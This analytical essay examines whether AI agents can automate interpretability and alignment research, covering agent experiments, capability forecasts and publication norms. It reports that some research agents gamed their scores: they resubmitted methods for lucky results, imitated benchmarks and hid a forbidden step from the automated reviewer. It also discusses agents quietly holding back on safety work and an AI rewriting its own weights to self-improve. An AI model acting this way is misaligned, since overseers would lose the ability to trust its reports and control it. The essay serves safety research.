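The best recent evidence for the first premise comes from research on training methods, not interpretability. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 could train ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, reward hacking and giving in to jailbreaks, out of small models.

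Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research and the other agents' results, propose a training method, and describe it in a short paper before seeing how it did. It then had about 30 minutes on one GPU to train the model. The agents could not use benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model. For each benchmark $b$, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

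$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

If training raises a model from 0.6 to 0.8, it closes half the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks. Values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43, so a method could not do well if it neglected one benchmark.

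For all ten behaviours, the top-ranked method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. Methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The researchers also recruited 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, who proposed methods for seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

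The comparison is unfair to the people, as the study acknowledges. They had up to eight hours to write a proposal and no chance to test and revise it, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it includes some luck. The comparison is more informative about cost. Each agent's language model cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the GPUs. At the study's pay rate of $150 an hour, an eight-hour proposal from a person cost $1,200. Agents can make many more attempts for the same money, even if a typical attempt is worse.

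People still chose the behaviours, validated the benchmarks and built defences against cheating. The defences were necessary because some agents did cheat, and Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4% of 1,601 runs (about 38) for this reason. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, some built training data to imitate the benchmark, and some hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer.

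Agents do worse when the question is open-ended. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) gave unpublished research questions to agents that also ran on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same outcome. Two case studies can't establish a failure rate, but they are consistent with the results on interpretability tasks, where agents often wrote working code but drew unsupported conclusions.

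*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) explains why this difference matters for safety. Much alignment research consists of vague tasks that are hard to supervise, so agents could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. The developer would then be confident that an unsafe model was safe. This could happen even if the agents were trying to help, so a test for sabotage would not rule it out.

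The first premise is therefore already true of research that a program can score reliably, but much less certain for other research. Interpretability includes both kinds. A program can measure what happens when an agent patches an attention head, but it can't easily check whether the agent's explanation is right.

### A score for interpretability research

A 2025 proposal on an AI safety forum is meant to move more of interpretability into the first group. It would reward an interpretability method for helping with tasks that have checkable answers, instead of judging its explanations.

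The proposal involves two agents. A research agent invents a method $I$ and applies it once to a model, without knowing which tasks will follow. The results might be a set of features, a circuit or something new. A second agent then solves a series of unseen tasks $t$, once with these results and once without. The reward is

$$R(I) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} R_t\big(\text{gain in performance on } t,\ \text{computation saved on } t\big).$$

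One possible task is to estimate how well a model could do with the best possible prompt. Another is to predict which jailbreaks will still work on new requests. Finding either answer by trying everything takes a lot of computation, but a program can then check every later prediction against it. The proposal estimates that about 25 such tasks would be enough.

Testing on unseen tasks is meant to reward general knowledge of the model. A linear probe for harmful prompts may detect them very well, but it won't help much with other tasks. The method also has to outperform an agent that only observes the model's behaviour, so an explanation that sounds good but predicts nothing earns no reward.

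The scheme has weaknesses. The computation counted for each task excludes any analysis of the model done in advance, so the score could favour a method that takes far too much compute to apply often. Methods that work from outside the model might also win on every task, which the proposal gives a 15% probability. Varied prompts beat internal tools in *AuditBench*, which is a reason to take that outcome seriously.

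The proposal's most important weakness is that nobody can write down a score for the safety problems that matter most, such as whether a model would seek power in a situation that nobody has imagined. A developer could have another language model judge whether a situation brings out bad behaviour, but an agent that optimises against this judge would eventually learn to exploit its mistakes. Developers would therefore have to select methods on tasks they can check and rely on those methods also working on tasks they can't.

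### When agents might be ready

The same proposal assumes that automating open-ended interpretability research, including the invention of new approaches, requires agents with a time horizon of 40 to 1,000 hours. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. If the horizon doubles every 100 to 250 days, the proposal forecasts automation between 2027 and 2030, with 66% confidence.

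More recent figures from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March 2026, at 16 hours or more. Going from 16 hours to a horizon of $H$ hours takes $\log_2(H/16)$ doublings, which is 1.3 for 40 hours and about 6 for 1,000 hours. The table starts from the end of March 2026. It includes 170 hours, about one month of full-time work, because the proposal also assumes agents that match a professional researcher on tasks of that length.

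| Doubling time | 40 hours | 170 hours | 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days (METR's trend since 2024) | July 2026 | January 2027 | September 2027 |
| 120 days (several later estimates) | September 2026 | May 2027 | March 2028 |
| 196 days (METR's trend since 2019) | December 2026 | January 2028 | June 2029 |
| 250 days (slowest in the proposal) | February 2027 | July 2028 | May 2030 |

At the two faster rates, the one-month horizon would arrive in the first half of 2027 and the 1,000-hour horizon between late 2027 and early 2028. On these assumptions, the early part of the proposal's range is now more likely than the late part.

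The table is more precise than the evidence behind it. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the starting point is a lower bound and every later value is an extrapolation. The 89-day trend, from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), also predates a March correction that lowered recent values by up to 20%. Lowering the starting point by 20% would delay each date by about a third of a doubling, or one to three months.

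A larger uncertainty is whether time horizons measure the right ability. They are based on agents completing a task half the time, which is a low standard for research in which failures are hard to recognise. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents finished the engineering but reached results that the original researchers would not accept. A longer horizon would let agents run larger projects, but it would not by itself make their conclusions more reliable.

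### Whether more effort brings more understanding

The second premise is easiest to test where researchers agree on a measure of progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) applies economic models of innovation to AI research. It defines the return to research as the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance, so it doubles when that computation halves.

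They estimate that efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, which gives a return of $\ln 3/\ln 3 = 1$. More effort has therefore brought proportionally more progress in AI capabilities, although the estimate is rough and includes growth in computation for experiments as well as staff.

No similar estimate exists for interpretability, because the field has no agreed unit of understanding. Researchers can count circuits and features, but finding more of them doesn't always improve understanding, since several circuits can fit the same evidence. Experiments that distinguish between competing explanations improve it more.

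Cunningham and colleagues also model research in which AI improves only one of two necessary parts. If the amounts of computation required by the parts add up, overall efficiency $A$ depends on the efficiencies of the parts, $A_1$ and $A_2$, through

$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}.$$

If both start at 1, then $A$ is 0.5. Making the second part infinitely efficient raises $A$ only to 1, so overall efficiency doubles once and then stops growing. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and it has the same cause as the limit in Amdahl's law. Interpretability could plausibly follow this pattern if agents become excellent at finding circuits but not at validating explanations. Researchers would make several years of progress in a short time, then plateau until agents improved at validation.

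### Whether AI research is already accelerating itself

Capability research could escape such limits if better models sped up the research that produces still better models. Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong this feedback must be for progress to be self-sustaining, meaning that it keeps accelerating without more people or computation.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. With a return to research of 1, the condition is

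$$1 \times \varepsilon \times 6.5 > 1,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is roughly the proportional rise in research productivity from each additional ECI point. The 6.5 comes from data on how the index rises with training computation. It means that a 1% improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 points. If each point made research 15% more productive, those 0.065 points would make it about 1% more productive, which would lead to another 1% improvement in algorithms. The threshold is therefore about 15% per point.

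To estimate the current value, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Over roughly the same period, the reported benefit of AI to Anthropic's engineers rose from about nothing to a factor of four, or about 9% per point ($4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$). At that rate, each round of improvement is smaller than the one before, so progress doesn't sustain its own acceleration.

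The factor of four comes from the engineers' own estimates, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. They also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported a factor of 1.4 to 2, which would be only 2–4% per point over the same 16 points. But the benefit per point seems to be rising, so an average over the past may understate the current benefit. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

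Limited computation could slow the feedback even if agents keep improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If good ideas still need large experiments, a million extra agents would soon be waiting for GPUs. Some algorithmic improvements also work only in large models, so a better algorithm may have little effect until a developer has the computation to use it.

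### Whether interpretability would keep pace

People who expect powerful AI within a few years sometimes argue against fundamental interpretability research because they think it needs decades. An interpretability researcher replied on a forum that this overlooks why they expect powerful AI so soon. If agents speed up AI research by automating it, interpretability should speed up too, and decades of research could fit into months or years. Interpretability might even speed up more than capability research, because it depends less on hardware.

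Many circuit searches run on one GPU, while testing a new architecture can require training a large model. But interpretability's hardware advantage shrinks when researchers study larger models. Edge Pruning, for example, needed 32 GPUs for CodeLlama-13B.

Others in the discussion objected that only the AI systems would experience those decades. People would have months to follow the agents' discoveries and decide what to do next, and might have to rely on the agents' own advice. In terms of Amdahl's law, human oversight would be part of the work that isn't sped up. Contrary to most of the critics, one commenter concluded that people should do more conceptual work now, because agents can only finish a project that someone has defined well enough to give them.

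The timing may also be unfavourable. Agents could become dangerous before they speed up research much, or they could hold back on safety work just when it would be most useful. If they become good researchers, they might quickly rediscover everything people had found earlier, which would reduce the value of a head start. One participant concluded that research that depends on a huge later speed-up deserves about a third as much priority if powerful AI is less than three years away as it would if it were more than ten away.

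These objections weaken the claim that equal acceleration cancels out short timelines, but they don't refute the narrower claim that automation would speed up interpretability research. The disagreement is mainly about how much of that research people could use in time.

### One kind of understanding, two uses

The third premise is true in the sense that a circuit diagram can be used for more than one purpose. Similarly, the agents that Chen and colleagues built use safety benchmarks to search for methods that reduce deception, but a developer could substitute mathematics benchmarks and keep most of the system.

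Safety and capabilities would not necessarily gain equally. Suppose that interpretability contributes 20% of current progress in safety and 2% of current progress in capabilities, that contributions from different kinds of research add together, and that automation makes interpretability ten times as productive. Safety would then progress $0.8 + 0.2 \times 10 = 2.8$ times as fast, and capabilities only $0.98 + 0.02 \times 10 = 1.18$ times as fast. The percentages are invented because nobody has measured either one, but interpretability's mixed record of improving capabilities suggests that its share of capabilities progress is small.

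The calculation also assumes that developers use the agents only for interpretability. Agents good enough to do that research could probably also design architectures, clean training data and write faster code. A developer who wants a more capable model can assign them to this other work and measure the results on a benchmark. Most of the capability gain from automated researchers may therefore come from work other than interpretability, in which case restricting interpretability alone would do little to prevent it.

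Cunningham and colleagues expect automation to speed up narrow, easily verified tasks first, such as those in software and mathematics. This favours capability research, which has many such tasks. Safety research would benefit where it has good benchmarks, as in the work on the ten bad behaviours, and lag where it has to show that a model has no hidden problems.

### Rewriting a network as a program

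In the forum post *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide*, the pseudonymous writer RicG (2023) argues that interpretability could have a much larger effect on capabilities. RicG imagines an AI with general human-level ability that studies its own weights, works out which algorithms they carry out, and rewrites some of them as ordinary code. Because code is easier to understand and edit than weights, the AI could then improve its own reasoning directly, without training a new model. Limits on data and computation for training would no longer slow it down or give people time to react.

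RicG lists the argument's assumptions, several of them technical. A trained network must be convertible into algorithms that are easier to reason about and that run efficiently on available hardware. RicG considers the assumption about efficiency perhaps the shakiest. The argument also assumes that the AI's abilities would improve faster than its alignment, and that understanding one mind would not lead to a general theory of aligning others.

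The best example in the discussion is a small transformer that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. Researchers found that it used a strange, roundabout procedure. A programmer who understood the task could replace the network with a few instructions that were faster and more precise.

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated this kind of conversion for simple networks. Their method, MIPS, works on recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a hidden state $h$:

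$$h_i = f(h_{i-1}, x_i), \qquad y_i = g(h_i)$$

MIPS first searches for the smallest network that performs a task perfectly. It then simplifies the weights without changing the network's behaviour, and looks for whole numbers or bits in the hidden states. For example, states at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 differ by multiples of 1.5, so they can be written as $1.5k + 0.2$ with $k$ equal to 1, 2, 4 and 5. Once the states are whole numbers, MIPS searches for short formulas that connect each state to the next and writes the result as a Python program.

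A network trained to add binary numbers had four clusters of hidden states, which represented two bits: the current digit of the answer, $a$, and the carry, $b$. For the next pair of input digits $c$ and $d$, MIPS found that

$$a_{\text{new}} = b \oplus c \oplus d, \qquad b_{\text{new}} = 1 \text{ if } b + c + d > 1, \text{ otherwise } 0,$$

where $\oplus$ gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. This is ordinary column addition in base two. Michaud and colleagues then used verification software to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, including numbers that the network never saw. No circuit study in a language model has provided a comparable guarantee, so converting networks into programs could be very valuable for safety if it worked on larger models.

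MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 by writing programs from examples, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The benchmark included only tasks on which a recurrent network had reached perfect accuracy. MIPS failed when the hidden states were too imprecise to round correctly, and when a network stored information as a continuous quantity, as in the task of finding which of two numbers occurs more often in a list.

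The search also quickly becomes impractical. To interpret $b$ bits, MIPS tries all $(2^b)!$ ways of assigning clusters to bit strings, which is 24 for two bits, 40,320 for three, and about 21 trillion for four. Michaud and colleagues leave transformers and much larger networks to future work.

Even an exact program can be hard to read. MIPS produced two programs for summing the last five numbers in a list. The one it produced without simplifying the weights updated five variables with constants such as 190 and 480. When it simplified the weights, the resulting program stored the five numbers and added them. Someone could learn how to improve the algorithm only from the second program.

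MIPS therefore supports the first of RicG's technical assumptions for small networks with exact rules. Evidence from language models so far counts against it. Bushnaq and colleagues' graph for a single word in a small model still had 150 parts. Gao and colleagues' sparse models were more readable than ordinary models of similar ability, but needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation.

Critics of RicG expected this. One argued that arithmetic is an exception because people already know a short algorithm for it. Planning and perception depend on estimates of which things are related or promising. Networks learn these estimates from experience, and there may be no shorter way to describe them. A fixed program would also lose the network's ability to keep learning. RicG answered that the AI would have to replace only some parts of itself, and that deliberate design can reach solutions that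 gradual training can't, using the analogy that evolution never produced steel bones.

Another objection was that no network could hold a complete description of itself, to which the reply was that it could study itself piece by piece, as human researchers do. This is reasonable for a network made of separable parts, but backup components and cancelling effects make studying the parts separately harder. A critic also pointed out that an aligned AI would probably preserve its goals while improving itself, so the danger depends on the AI already being misaligned.

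The scenario remains possible, but agents have easier ways to improve AI. Like Chen and colleagues' agents, they can change the training code, test the result on a benchmark, and keep the change if the score rises, without knowing which algorithm the weights implement.

### Why equal speed-ups can change the risk

Even if automation sped up safety and capability research by the same factor, safety could end up better or worse off, because there is some work that no agent can speed up.

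Let $R_s$ be the years of research needed for adequate safeguards, and $F_s$ the years of other work, such as passing laws, training inspectors and observing systems in use. Let $R_c$ and $F_c$ be the same quantities for a dangerous capability. If research becomes $S$ times as fast, the safeguards are ready before the capability by

$$L = (F_c - F_s) + \frac{R_c - R_s}{S} \text{ years}.$$

Suppose the safeguards need ten years of research and two years of other work, while the capability needs 15 years of research and nothing else. Without automation, the safeguards are ready three years before the capability. If research becomes ten times as fast but the other work doesn't speed up, the safeguards take three years and the capability takes one and a half, so the safeguards are ready 18 months after the capability. Both are ready at the same time if research becomes 2.5 times as fast ($S =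 2.5$).

A different amount of fixed work can reverse the result. If ten of the capability's 15 years are research and the other five go to building data centres, the safeguards stay three years ahead at any speed. As $S$ grows, the outcome depends less on the difference in research and more on the difference in fixed work. Cunningham and colleagues describe such work on both sides. Laws and democratic procedures may not adapt in time, but power supplies, investment and local opposition to data centres can slow capabilities.

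Even if automation speeds up both fields equally, it can also produce less reliable research in safety than in capabilities. A failed capability method usually scores poorly on benchmarks, so its developer discards it. A method for detecting deception can fail without anyone noticing, because a deceptive model and an honest one may look the same in the test. If both fields produce ten times as many results, safety researchers may also accumulate ten times as many undetected errors.

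### What to publish and what to work on

These differences explain why some researchers want to control who benefits first from interpretability. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Nate Soares (2023) supports the research but encourages people to keep any insight private if it could significantly advance capabilities. He thought the field was not yet close to such insights and that secrecy would slow its growth. But he expected that if the field made enough progress to matter for safety, it would find serious capability improvements before it solved the safety problem. He would like researchers at different organisations to share results within a network whose members promise not to use them to advance capabilities.

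A forum post from the same month proposed deciding case by case how widely to share research. Researchers would show work that could greatly advance capabilities to a few trusted people first and publish the rest widely. On this approach, describing one more circuit carries very little risk, detection methods such as probes carry somewhat more, and basic discoveries about how networks represent information carry the most. The post advised caution because nobody can withdraw an idea once it is online, and because a few discoveries probably account for most of the benefit and most of the harm. One interpretability researcher who contributed to the post thought that choosing the right projects mattered more than deciding whether to publish them, and that newcomers worried far too much.

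In *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, written for Convergence Analysis, Mckernon and Shovelain (2023) focus on which interpretability work is safer. They prefer research into an AI's values to research into its plans, because knowledge of its plans could help it plan better. They also prefer methods that explain a model to people over methods that explain it to an AI, because the AI might use them to improve itself. They acknowledge that avoiding the field is also risky, because companies may continue the research with less care.

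| | Main recommendation | Work considered riskiest |
|---|---|---|
| Soares | Share sensitive insights only within a committed network | Any that could significantly advance capabilities |
| The case-by-case proposal | Choose the audience for each result separately | Basic discoveries about how networks work |
| Mckernon and Shovelain | Choose safer topics, or proceed cautiously | Methods that let an AI interpret itself |

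Later work has made some of these distinctions harder to apply. Probes looked fairly harmless as detectors, but Prasad and colleagues turned them into training rewards. Explaining a model to people is also harder to separate from explaining it to an AI, since interpretability agents now read the evidence first and write the explanations that people see. Mckernon and Shovelain's main example of interpretability improving capabilities, DeepMind's Chinchilla, is weak because it came from measuring how performance depends on a model's size and training data, not from looking inside a model.

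Secrecy would also have drawbacks. A commenter on Soares's post compared interpretability to other technologies, which improve through thousands of small changes by the people who use them. The commenter preferred a future in which capabilities arrive six months earlier but everyone has good tools for examining models. The comparison fits software such as *circuit-tracer* better than a single theoretical breakthrough, which a small group could keep to itself with fewer drawbacks. Another commenter warned that if only cautious researchers stop publishing, the people who keep building on one another's work will be those least worried about the risks.

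Automation makes publishing a method more dangerous if agents can turn it into a working system within hours, but it also makes secrecy less effective if other companies' agents can rediscover the method. A large developer with its own agents loses less by working privately than a university group does. If it did work privately, outside researchers would have fewer ways to check its claim that automated research had made a model safe.
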